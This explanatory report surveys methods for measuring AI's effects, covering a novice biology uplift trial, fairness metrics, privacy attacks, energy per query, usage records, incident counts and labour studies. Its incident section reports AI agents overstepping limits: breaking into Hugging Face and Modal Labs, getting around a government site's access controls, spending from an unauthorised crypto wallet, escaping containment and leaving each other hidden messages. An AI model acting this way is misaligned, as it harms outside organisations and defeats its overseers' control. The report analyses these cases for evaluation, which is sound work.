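Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this over eight weeks with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. All participants received four hours of training in using language models, then worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that modelled skills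 that could be misused. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which participants had access to AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without AI (6.6 percent). Subject experts had predicted 27 percent, and practised forecasters had predicted 12 percent.

This result leaves open whether AI made a difference. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have made success much rarer or more than twice as common. The upper end of that interval is important when assessing a danger, since "no significant difference" can mean that the trial was too small. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At a base rate of 6.6 percent, a trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting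 a doubling.

Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. The team tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In a statistical model pooling all five tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The team devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

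The main analysis counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not completing the work. Without them, the difference in growing cells becomes statistically significant, at 79.7 against 62.5 percent. But people may leave for reasons connected with the help they are getting, so the analysis that includes everyone is safer.

The models helped little despite their high benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, although heavier use did not predict success in growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people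 learn manual skills more easily by watching. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial's result is not an upper limit on how much AI can help novices. Participants used models from mid-2025, and most participants were undergraduates with little practice in getting difficult answers out of a model. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and materials, and made some tasks easier than the real ones. These choices could bias the estimate in different directions.

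### Guidance from RAND and NIST

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers uplift studies as well as benchmarks for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Its intended readers include companies that must evaluate their models under the EU's AI Act, but the suggestions are voluntary. RAND organises them by stage: design, implementation, execution and documentation. They are meant to improve reproducibility, external validity and internal validity, which is the degree to which a difference seen in a study is due to the AI.

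NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduced the first public draft of the agency's guidance, SP 2400-801, on 24 November. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now uses in place of "AI". The text may change after public comment.

Interviews by Paskov and colleagues, most of whom work outside government, show that guidance of this kind has many questions to settle. The experts they interviewed suggested remedies for many common problems, but most of these remedies still involve a difficult choice.

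| Problem | Suggested remedy | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The task covers only one way of reaching a goal | Shared libraries of tasks, with experts consulted on how realistic they are | Whether people would gain more from AI on another route |
| Studies use different control groups | Standard control conditions for common settings, and a clear account of what AI replaces | What to compare with once most software includes AI |
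| People differ in their skill with AI | Training, or measuring skill and balancing the groups | How skilled later users will be |
| People in the control group use AI secretly | Restricted laptops, monitoring, and a chance to confess without penalty | How to reward effort without also rewarding cheating |
| People know whether they have AI | Assessors who do not know | Whether expectations distort the result or belong to normal use |
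| Companies or security rules keep methods secret | Fuller reports for readers with approved access | Who gets access, and who decides |

A common rule for control groups would probably help the most. Without such a rule, "uplift" from AI can mean an improvement over using a search engine in one study and over having no help at all in another.

### Slow, costly and artificial?

Critics say that trials are too slow for AI. Companies often plan to release a model only days or weeks after finishing it, and developers launched four leading models while the laboratory trial was running. A model can also change during a trial without anyone telling the researchers. One interviewed expert noticed the same model starting to refuse more requests. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* describes calls in the social sector to abandon trials for faster methods, but argues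 for keeping trials.

Access to a fixed version of a model would prevent changes during a trial, if the developer agrees to provide it, but it would not make the results current. One of the leaders of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker benchmarks that companies run on each model. This is sensible, but researchers would need several trials before they knew how a rise in benchmark scores relates to people's results. The proposal also assumes that a company can strengthen a model's safeguards if a later trial reveals a danger, which it cannot do once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

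Participants often differ from the people a study is meant to inform us about. One researcher studying legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much, and researchers cannot recruit a representative sample of terrorists. Where possible, it helps to choose participants who fit the decision, as when a school authority tests its tutoring system on its own pupils. This is harder in misuse studies, because the danger may come from a few unusually capable people, and researchers can learn little about them from an average over ordinary volunteers.

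Cost is a weaker objection for large companies and governments than for universities. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. According to METR, that is less than the $2.9 million spent on LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, but more than the estimated $0.4 million spent on another. Staff were harder to find than money, because the trial took four people over a year. Testing a new model in a trial also requires new participants, whereas a benchmark can simply be rerun, although many benchmarks are saturated within months.

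*We need to get serious about uplift studies* describes a cheaper design that would cost about $10,000 per model. Engineers would complete 50 tasks with AI, and researchers would only estimate how long the work would take without it. Such an estimate is a poor substitute for a control group, since developers in METR's study misjudged the effect of AI on their own work by about 40 percentage points.

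Slow effects are the hardest to measure. A pupil might score higher while using an AI tutor but learn less over several years, or a novice might benefit little from a model at first but much more after six months of practice. Longer trials can detect such changes, especially if they include a later test without AI. But during a longer trial, the model is also more likely to change and the control group is more likely to use AI. Paskov and colleagues report one expert's suggestion to use the staged launches that companies often carry out anyway. If technical limits determine which offices get a system first, researchers can compare them with offices still waiting, at little extra cost. The comparison has to end when the last offices get the system, so it would still miss effects that take years to appear.

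## Laboratory measurements of bias, privacy loss and energy use

Trials with people take months, but evaluators can measure some social effects much sooner, before the public has used the model, by testing the model itself or the machines that run it. The main examples are bias, loss of privacy and energy use, which differ a lot in how well evaluators can measure them. Energy has an agreed unit, whereas research on hiring alone uses 21 fairness metrics.

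### Three definitions of fairness

Suppose an employer uses a program to recommend applicants for interview. In group A, 50 percent of applicants are suitable for the job. In group B only 20 percent are, perhaps because fewer of them could get the right training. The program recommends 80 percent of the suitable applicants in each group and, by mistake, 10 percent of the others. Whether it is fair depends on the definition:

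- Demographic parity: the program recommends the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates: it recommends the same share of the suitable applicants in each group, and the same share of the unsuitable ones.
- Equal predictive value: a recommendation is right equally often in each group.

With 1,000 applicants from each group, the results are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
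| Suitable and recommended | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable but recommended | 50 | 80 |
| Share of the group recommended | 45% | 24% |
| Share of recommendations that are right | 400/450 = 89% | 160/240 = 67% |

The program has equal error rates but fails the other two definitions. Better engineering would not help much, because the conflict comes from the arithmetic:

odds that a recommendation is right = (share of suitable applicants recommended / share of unsuitable applicants recommended) × odds that an applicant is suitable

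The fraction is 0.8/0.1 = 8 in both groups. The odds of being suitable are 1 to 1 in group A and 1 to 4 in group B, so multiplying by 8 gives odds of 8 to 1 and 2 to 1 that a recommendation is right. These odds will differ between groups for any program that makes some right and some wrong recommendations, if its error rates are the same in both groups and the groups differ in suitability. A perfect program would satisfy two of the definitions, but it would still recommend 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B.

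The employer could equalise the predictive values by cutting the wrong recommendations in group B from 80 to 20. An unsuitable applicant from group A would then be four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. The employer could reach demographic parity by recommending 450 people from group B, but at least 250 of them would be unsuitable.

People who favour demographic parity often distrust the data on who is suitable. If those data come from managers' past ratings, and the managers underrated group B, tests based on the other two definitions will reflect the managers' prejudice. Critics of parity reply that it ignores real differences in training and can put people in jobs they cannot do. An employer can measure how much increasing one kind of fairness would reduce another, but measurement cannot settle this disagreement.

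### Bias tests for language models

One common bias test uses questions that invite a stereotyped answer, such as "An older and a younger colleague tried the new software. Who struggled with it?" The text doesn't say who struggled, so the correct answer is that it is impossible to tell. Suppose a model gives that answer 90 percent of the time, names the older colleague 8 percent of the time and names the younger one 2 percent of the time. One evaluator could correctly report that 8 percent of all the model's answers were stereotyped, and another that 80 percent of the answers naming someone were.

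A matched-prompt test changes a single detail, such as the name on a CV, and compares the outputs. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 CVs twice, once with a name common among white Americans and once with a name common among Black Americans. In 60 cases it recommends only the version with the white name, and in 40 only the version with the Black name. The gap in recommendation rates is 2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just above 0 to just under 4, but the recommendation changed for 10 percent of the CVs. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs, so the evaluator should also submit each CV twice under the same name to measure that variation.

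Matched CVs avoid the conflict between the definitions of fairness. The two sets of applicants are equally suitable by design, so a program with equal error rates will also have equal selection rates and predictive values. Real applicants are not matched in this way, so a program that passes the test may still produce unequal results when an employer uses it.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed a large matched test from 2024 in which language models ranked CVs for nine occupations. It measured disparate impact, the lowest group's selection rate divided by the highest group's. By convention in employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The employer's program above would fall below this threshold, with a ratio of 24/45 = 0.53, despite its equal error rates.

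For one of the models, GritLM, the average ratio between white and Black men was 0.763, with a 95 percent interval from 0.759 to 0.768. Individual rankings ranged from 0.042 to 1, and 55 percent fell below 0.8. Wilson and colleagues then tried a threshold of 0.666, which corresponds to choosing 30 white men and 20 Black men. They justify this threshold by statistical significance, and 21 percent of rankings fell below it. Both percentages have a margin of error of about one point either way, so the choice of threshold affected the result far more than chance did.

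Wilson and colleagues also reviewed the metrics in 22 studies of hiring tools from an earlier survey by Fabris and others. Twenty of the 21 metrics measure the size of a disparity. The other is a probability, which measures how well a program can guess a trait such as an applicant's gender from supposedly neutral data. An evaluator can still count how often a disparity crosses a threshold, as Wilson and colleagues did, so the shortage of probability metrics is a less serious weakness than the lack of error margins. Of 28 sets of results, 21 had no error margins, and only four had one for every result.

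There is little evidence that scores on either kind of test predict discrimination in use. Matched prompts are probably the better guide, because they can copy the task an employer will give the model. A model trained to answer "cannot tell" to stereotype questions may still rank CVs differently depending on the applicant's name, since ranking requires no statement about a group. But even the CV study does not closely reproduce real hiring. Wilson and colleagues rate the knowledge behind their analysis as weak, partly because it includes no human recruiters and simplifies how much CVs vary. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, treat biased associations in a model as a useful rule of thumb, but argue that linking them to systemic discrimination requires evidence from society. A direct check would compare the test scores of several models with the decisions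 of employers who use them.

### Privacy: attacks and guarantees

Models can memorise parts of their training data, including phone numbers and medical details. In an extraction test, an evaluator gives the model the beginning of a training document and checks whether it reproduces the rest. The result is the share of tested documents that the model reproduces.

A membership test measures whether an attacker can tell if a particular record was in the training data. Models usually predict text they trained on slightly better than similar new text, and the attacker looks for that difference. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if all the records came from patients of an addiction clinic.

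Average accuracy is a poor way to report a membership test. Suppose an attacker faces 1,000 records from the training data and 1,000 others, identifies 20 of the training records with certainty and guesses the rest. The attacker will be right about 50.5 percent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss, yet 20 people have lost their privacy. A more informative measure is how many training records an attack finds while wrongly flagging almost no others. The two sets of records must also be alike. If all the training records are older, the attack may succeed just by recognising dates.

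Extraction attacks can show that a model leaks at least a certain amount of its training data, but they cannot set an upper limit on leakage. If an evaluator tries to extract 10,000 randomly chosen training documents and recovers none, the true recovery rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. For a model trained on a billion documents, the same attack might work on up to 300,000 of them. That estimate covers only the attack tested, and someone with better prompts or access to the model's weights might recover documents that the evaluator could not.

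Differential privacy does set an upper limit, through a mathematical guarantee about the training process. Imagine that a developer trains a model with Ana's data and again without it. Training involves random noise, so either run could produce many different models. The guarantee is that, for any set S of possible models,

P(model in S, with Ana's data) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, without Ana's data) + δ

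and the same holds with the two cases swapped. Here ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss and δ (delta) a tiny allowance for failure. If δ is negligible, an attacker who starts out 50 percent sure that the developer used Ana's data can become at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) sure by studying the model. That is 52.5 percent for ε = 0.1, 73 percent for ε = 1 and 99.97 percent for ε = 8. A developer who advertises "differential privacy" without stating ε has promised very little.

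Developers typically achieve the guarantee by limiting each training example's influence and adding noise, which tends to make the model less accurate. The guarantee also depends on what counts as one example. If it covers single documents and Ana appears in 50 of them, her protection is much weaker. The guarantee does not prevent correct inferences from general patterns. A model may predict that Ana, as a smoker, has a higher risk of lung disease, whether or not it trained on her records.

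Attacks can also check differential privacy guarantees. If an attack identifies 20 percent of the training records and wrongly flags 1 percent of other records as training data, then ε must be at least ln(0.20/0.01) ≈ 3, ignoring δ and sampling error, so a developer's claim of ε = 1 would be wrong.

Reuel and colleagues attribute the sparse reporting on privacy to a lack of reliable methods. Such methods are lacking for privacy as a whole, but developers can run all of the tests above because they have the training data. Outsiders usually don't have that data and have to guess what a model may have memorised.

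### Energy per query

Energy is power multiplied by time. Suppose a server draws 7,000 watts while it handles many requests at once. Each second it can read 50,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words, or write 5,000. A prompt of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 500 takes up 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12 seconds of the server's time, so

energy = 7,000 × 0.12 / 3,600 ≈ 0.23 watt-hours (Wh)

If the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the same request takes about 4.1 Wh. Energy per request also rises if the server handles fewer requests at once.

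The figure depends heavily on the measurement boundary, meaning which equipment and activities the evaluator includes. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of the machines that run Google's Gemini assistant. Every row of this table except the last gives its results for the median text prompt in May 2025.

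| What the figure includes | Wh per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips only, in the most efficient tenth of data centres | 0.10 |
| AI chips only, average of all data centres | 0.14 |
| Plus the servers' ordinary processors and memory | 0.20 |
| Plus idle machines held in reserve | 0.22 |
| Plus cooling and other data centre overhead | 0.24 |
| Plus a share of training | about 0.27 to 0.30 |

Google left out training, users' devices and the networks outside its data centres. The last row is a rough calculation from Michigan Engineering's (2026) figure that 80 to 90 percent of AI's energy goes to answering requests. The calculation assumes that the rest goes to training and that Google's split is typical.

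Many researchers measure only the energy used by AI chips. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) estimates that these chips account for 50 to 70 percent of a data centre's power, so a chip-only figure must be multiplied by about 1.4 to 2 to cover the whole centre. Google's own numbers imply a factor of 1.7. Results also depend on test conditions. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) warns that many benchmarks don't group requests the way companies do in practice. Elsworth and colleagues compare two benchmarks of the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, whose results differed sixfold, from about 0.28 to 1.7 Wh per prompt.

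OpenAI has published an "average" of 0.34 Wh without explaining its method, while Microsoft and Google have published medians of 0.31 Wh and 0.24 Wh, so the similarity of the three figures may be partly a coincidence.

### Typical requests and total energy

A median is a bad basis for estimating a total. If nine requests use 0.3 Wh each and a tenth uses 4 Wh, the median is 0.3 Wh and the mean is 0.67 Wh, so multiplying the median by ten misses more than half of the energy. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) simulated AI use at Australian universities and found a similar pattern, with the top tenth of requests using about 60 percent of the energy. Agents also send many requests that users never see. For these two reasons, multiplying a typical figure by the number of visible prompts underestimated the total in the simulation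 by a factor of 3.4.

That factor depends on an assumed mix of tasks. The underlying hardware model is also imprecise. In 13 test cases, its predictions of processing speed were typically off by a factor of about 1.6. For a university with 20,000 students, Garland and Heneghan estimate 17.3 megawatt-hours a year, with a range of 3.1 to 47.1.

To calculate its median energy per prompt, Google ranks its models by average energy per prompt and reports the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. It says this figure fell 33-fold in a year, mostly because of improvements to its models. The figure would drop if Google moved the middle prompt to a smaller model, even if the heaviest requests still used as much energy as before.

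### Public ratings and estimates for closed models

The AI Energy Score is a public rating that compares models' energy use on the same hardware. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* describes a rating of one to five stars for each task, like the labels on household appliances. According to Elsworth and colleagues, the tests focus on the chips and process one request at a time, which probably makes the energy per prompt higher than in normal service. The stars are still useful for comparing models, although their ranking could change if some models benefit more than others from processing requests together.

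The project tested 40 open models in December 2025. *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025) reports that models with reasoning used 30 times as much energy on average as models without it, mainly because they wrote much more text. A small version of DeepSeek's R1 went from using 0.05 Wh per prompt to 7.6 Wh when the researchers switched reasoning on. A single star rating for a model with adjustable reasoning could therefore be badly misleading.

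Outsiders cannot directly measure the energy use of closed models, and Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) notes that no AI company has published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. The Sustainable AI Group, an advisory company, estimates these differences by measuring more than 20 open models and matching closed models to those that perform similarly. It finds that the choice of model can change the energy used for a task more than 30-fold, and that a typical session with an agent uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat. It sees no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use, which makes Google's 33-fold improvement harder to generalise. The estimates for closed models depend on how well they are matched to open ones, which nobody can check properly until developers publish measurements. The company's head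 also co-led the AI Energy Score, so the two projects are not fully independent.

### From energy to carbon and water

To calculate emissions, an evaluator multiplies energy use by the emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity, then adds a share of the emissions from making the hardware. The total is expressed in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO₂e), which also counts other greenhouse gases. For Google's figure of 0.24 Wh, the emissions from electricity vary widely with the assumed power source.

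| Source of electricity | Grams of CO₂e per kWh | Grams of CO₂e per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Google's average after clean-energy purchases | 94 | 0.02 |
| Google's average for the local grids | 345 | 0.08 |
| Gas generators at the data centre | 640 | 0.15 |

Google uses the lowest emissions factor, which credits it for the clean energy it buys, and adds 0.01 grams for hardware. The highest is the default in the Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, which also assumes much more overhead for cooling and power distribution. With the dashboard's emissions factor and overhead, the same computation would emit about 0.20 grams, nine times Google's figure for electricity. Anyone comparing the efficiency of two models should compare their energy use or apply the same emissions factor to both.

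Google calculates water use similarly, multiplying the energy per prompt, without the overhead, by 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour to get 0.26 millilitres, or about five drops. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, points out that this leaves out the water that power plants use. If those plants consumed 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, the total would nearly triple.

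An international standard, ISO/IEC 21031:2024, defines how to calculate a rate of carbon emissions for software. In December 2025 an industry consortium approved an extension for AI. The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* describes the extension's two scores, a provider score that includes training and a consumer score that covers emissions during use. Training emissions are therefore counted, but separately from those of each query. The extension allows different units, such as tokens or whole responses, which can make comparisons misleading. A model that writes 20 times as much as another to reach the same answer can still have the same emissions per token, so emissions per completed task would be more useful to a buyer.

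### How mature are these measurements?

These ratings apply the five criteria from the first section.

| Criterion | Bias | Privacy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition | No; definitions conflict | Yes for specific tests, no for privacy as a whole | Yes for energy, but boundaries for a query vary |
| Repeatable procedure | Yes, if the evaluator publishes prompts and settings | Yes, with access to the training data | Yes, with access to the hardware |
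| Stated uncertainty | Seldom | Possible, but does not cover better attacks | Seldom in companies' figures |
| Comparability between evaluators | Low | Low unless attacks and data match | High on the same hardware, low between companies |
| Link to outcomes | Weak | Direct for extracted personal data, weaker otherwise | Direct for electricity, less so for carbon and water |
| Overall maturity | Low | Medium | High, where evaluators have access |

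The main remaining problem in measuring energy use is access to data. The companies that run the largest models could measure each one with equipment they already have, as Google has done for its assistant, but few publish the results, and Reuel and colleagues found that reporting has declined. A rule requiring companies to disclose energy use within a common measurement boundary would fix much of this. A disclosure rule for bias would first have to specify what developers should measure, and the appropriate measure may differ between a hiring tool and a medical one.

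## Records and statistics from systems in use

Laboratory tests can only find problems that evaluators thought of and that appear in the limited number of cases they run. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of producing it, whereas ten million real conversations will contain about 100 examples. Records from use also show what people do with an AI system when nobody has set them a task, and how this changes over months or years. But people are not randomly assigned to use the system, as they would be in a randomised trial, so the records rarely show what would have happened without AI. The records also have gaps, which depend on who keeps them and why.

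### Usage records

AI companies store enormous numbers of conversations, many of them private. Anthropic studies its own with Clio, a tool that has language models do the reading. *Clio* (2024) and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, describe how it works:

1. A model extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as the topic, the language and the number of turns. It has instructions to leave out personal details.
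2. Software converts one facet, for example the topic, into a list of numbers that places similar conversations close together, and then groups neighbours.
3. A second model reads a random sample of facets from each group and writes a summary.
4. A third model scores each summary for privacy, from 1 (it contains names or other identifiers) to 5 (it contains only general details).
5. The groups form a hierarchy, so an analyst can go from "writing assistance" down to help with writing a dark comedy.

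These protections depend on models following instructions, so Clio offers no mathematical guarantee like that of differential privacy.

Anthropic (2026) used automated classifiers for the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The classifiers found an identifiable product in 93 percent of conversations, most often an explanation (17 percent), a document or report (15 percent) or guidance (11 percent). Personal use rose from around 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. Work conversations were assigned to occupations by task, which is a poor indicator of users' actual occupations. In a linked survey, 23 percent of users were managers, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions, probably because managers use Claude for other tasks.

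A working paper on ChatGPT covered about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, and no researcher saw any of the messages, according to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard. The researchers also sent approved queries to a secure database, which returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University. The researchers estimated that work-related messages rose from 213 million to 716 million a day between June 2024 and June 2025, while their share of all messages fell from 47 to 27 percent. Depending on the measure used, a headline could therefore say that use at work had more than tripled or that ChatGPT was becoming less of a work tool.

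With samples this large, chance hardly matters, but classifier errors do not shrink as the sample grows. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical blog post, points out that the researchers checked their classifiers on only 149 conversations. Human raters agreed moderately on the topic (a kappa of 0.46) and barely at all on the quality of the interaction (0.13). In its January report, Anthropic (2026) estimated how successful Claude was by asking Claude about the transcripts, but a transcript usually ends before the user finds out whether the answer worked.

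The ChatGPT study left out business accounts, people under 18 and logged-out users. In Anthropic's survey, about 30 percent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of US workers, and only 12 percent were women. People who tried AI and gave it up are missing from both studies. Each company also has data only on its own products, so a person who switches from ChatGPT to Claude looks like a lost user in OpenAI's records and a new user in Anthropic's.

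Usage records are better for finding unexpected faults than for estimating how common they are. OpenAI has models search past conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, then judge whether ChatGPT did something to cause it. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain problems. The search will miss cases where flattery or a wrong answer pleases the user.

### Incident reports

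The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is an incident because users lost data, while *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) is a hazard because nobody had yet been harmed. Wei and Heim (2025) define incidents more broadly in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, including events that could have caused harm but did not.

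One event can also have more than one entry. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and a customer's account at the computing company Modal Labs. The OECD's monitor has one entry called *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) and another, three days later, called *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), so anyone who adds up entries will count those breaches twice.

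After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began to publish cases in which its agents ignored instructions or did things their developers had not authorised. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the six cases released in September as the first reports under a new framework. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports a total of 19 by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had not found or disclosed them until months later. In one case, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, after questioning whether it had permission and reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". The cases are evidence of effects on outsiders,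 but because several happened during OpenAI's own testing, they give little indication of how often customers' agents misbehave.

The number of cases depends heavily on who looks and what they count. OpenAI at first kept quiet about agents that had taken over a German-language wiki. Its reason, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, was that the episode was similar to others it had already shared. Outside researchers documented more than 15,000 edits there. Fortune (2026) reported that others found agents leaving each other links on a chemistry wiki built by a teacher and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites. By 26 September OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of misaligned activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The total for roughly the same period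 is therefore 19 published cases, over 100 organisations or more than 15,000 individual actions.

Incident counts also make companies that disclose more look worse. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, of which 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that published nothing would have had a count of zero, so these figures don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

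A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of sessions, and an estimate of how many cases go unreported. This invented example shows how a count can mislead:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 1 million | 4 million |
| Incidents per million sessions | 100 | 50 |
| Actual incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Share found and published | 10% | 20% |
| Published incidents | 10 | 40 |

The published count of incidents can quadruple even as agents become half as likely to misbehave, if they are used eight times as much. Calculating a rate corrects for growth in use, but a rate based on an unrepresentative sample is little more useful than a raw count. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study that found 698 credible cases among more than 180,000 transcripts posted on the social network X. That is about 0.4 percent of the transcripts, but people tend to post unusual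 ones, so the figure can't be taken as the rate in ordinary use.

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations, could help estimate how many incidents are missing from the records. Suppose a company finds 40 incidents and outside researchers, searching independently, find 30, of which 12 are on the company's list. This overlap suggests that the company finds 40 percent of all incidents, so there are about 100 in total. If both searches tend to find the most conspicuous incidents, the true total is higher.

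### Exposure scores and jobs

An exposure score is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or already does. Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks, a language model could in theory do 12 of them, and usage records show people giving 5 of them to Claude. Theoretical exposure is then 60 percent and observed exposure 25 percent. Anthropic also asked about 9,700 users what share of their work AI could do on its own, which it calls reported exposure. This generally fell between observed and theoretical exposure. Anthropic suggests that it was higher than observed exposure because few people do every task in their occupation and because the survey reached heavier users. Observed exposure also leaves out work people do with rival products.

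A high score does not mean jobs will disappear. If AI halves the cost of reviewing a contract, clients may ask for more than twice as many reviews.

To estimate AI's effect on employment, economists often use a method called difference-in-differences. They compare the change in exposed occupations with the change in other occupations over the same period:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (others after − others before)

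In this invented example, both groups start with the same number of jobs, set at 100.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 100 | 92 | −8 |
| Other occupations | 100 | 97 | −3 |
| Estimated effect of AI | | | −5 |

The fall of 3 in the other occupations is used to estimate the effect of everything that affected both groups, such as higher interest rates. The method assumes that without AI the two groups would have changed by the same amount. This assumption would be wrong if technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and were cutting back anyway. Economists therefore check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. AI can also affect the comparison group. If people who lost exposed jobs filled 2 of the 97 jobs in other occupations, and those 2 jobs would otherwise have stayed empty, the comparison group would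 have fallen to 95 without AI and the true effect would be −3.

Two studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about AI's effects on workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a large US payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, even after the researchers accounted for company-wide shocks. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and their margins of error ruled out average effects above 1 percent.

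Both studies could be right. The Danish averages cover workers of all ages, so they could hide a fall among beginners, and Danish employers may have reacted differently from American ones. The American study compares occupations, so other explanations, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom, are harder to rule out. Both studies also predate the AI agents of 2026.

Newer evidence fits the idea that hiring changes before layoffs do, but it is weaker. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, in which researchers heard about few layoffs but reduced hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. By August, Anthropic's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Both studies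 cover keen adopters, were published by a company that sells AI, and lack a comparison group of companies that don't use it.

### Why a productivity figure cannot isolate AI

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. If AI makes 5 percent of a country's working hours 20 percent more productive, national productivity will rise by about 1 percent. Spread over three years, that is roughly a third of a percentage point a year, which ordinary ups and downs in the economy can easily hide.

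Statisticians can divide productivity growth into contributions from equipment, workers' skills and a remainder for everything else, but there is no separate category for AI. A new data centre counts as equipment, while a better way of organising an office with AI falls into the remainder, along with every other improvement and any errors in the data. Companies may also spend months learning to use AI, which lowers their measured productivity before raising it.

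Average productivity can rise when nobody works any better. Suppose 50 people produce 10 units an hour each and 50 others produce 20, so the average is 15. If ten of the first group lose their jobs, total output falls from 1,500 to 1,400 units an hour, but the average rises to 1,400/90 = 15.6, an increase of almost 4 percent.

Data on individual companies or workers are more informative. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that they produced more code as they adopted new AI tools. This method controls for fixed differences between people, such as talent, but not for growing experience, and it does not show that more code is more valuable.

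### Auditing a single project

National statistics say nothing about whether a particular project does any good. The Impact-AI method is an attempt to find out, mainly for projects that claim to serve society or the environment. Züger, State and Winter (2026), in *Impact Matters!*, developed it at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, with Greenpeace and another non-profit group, Economy for the Common Good. Outside auditors examine an AI system that is already in use:

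1. They read public information and internal documents, talk to independent experts in the field and adapt the questions to the project.
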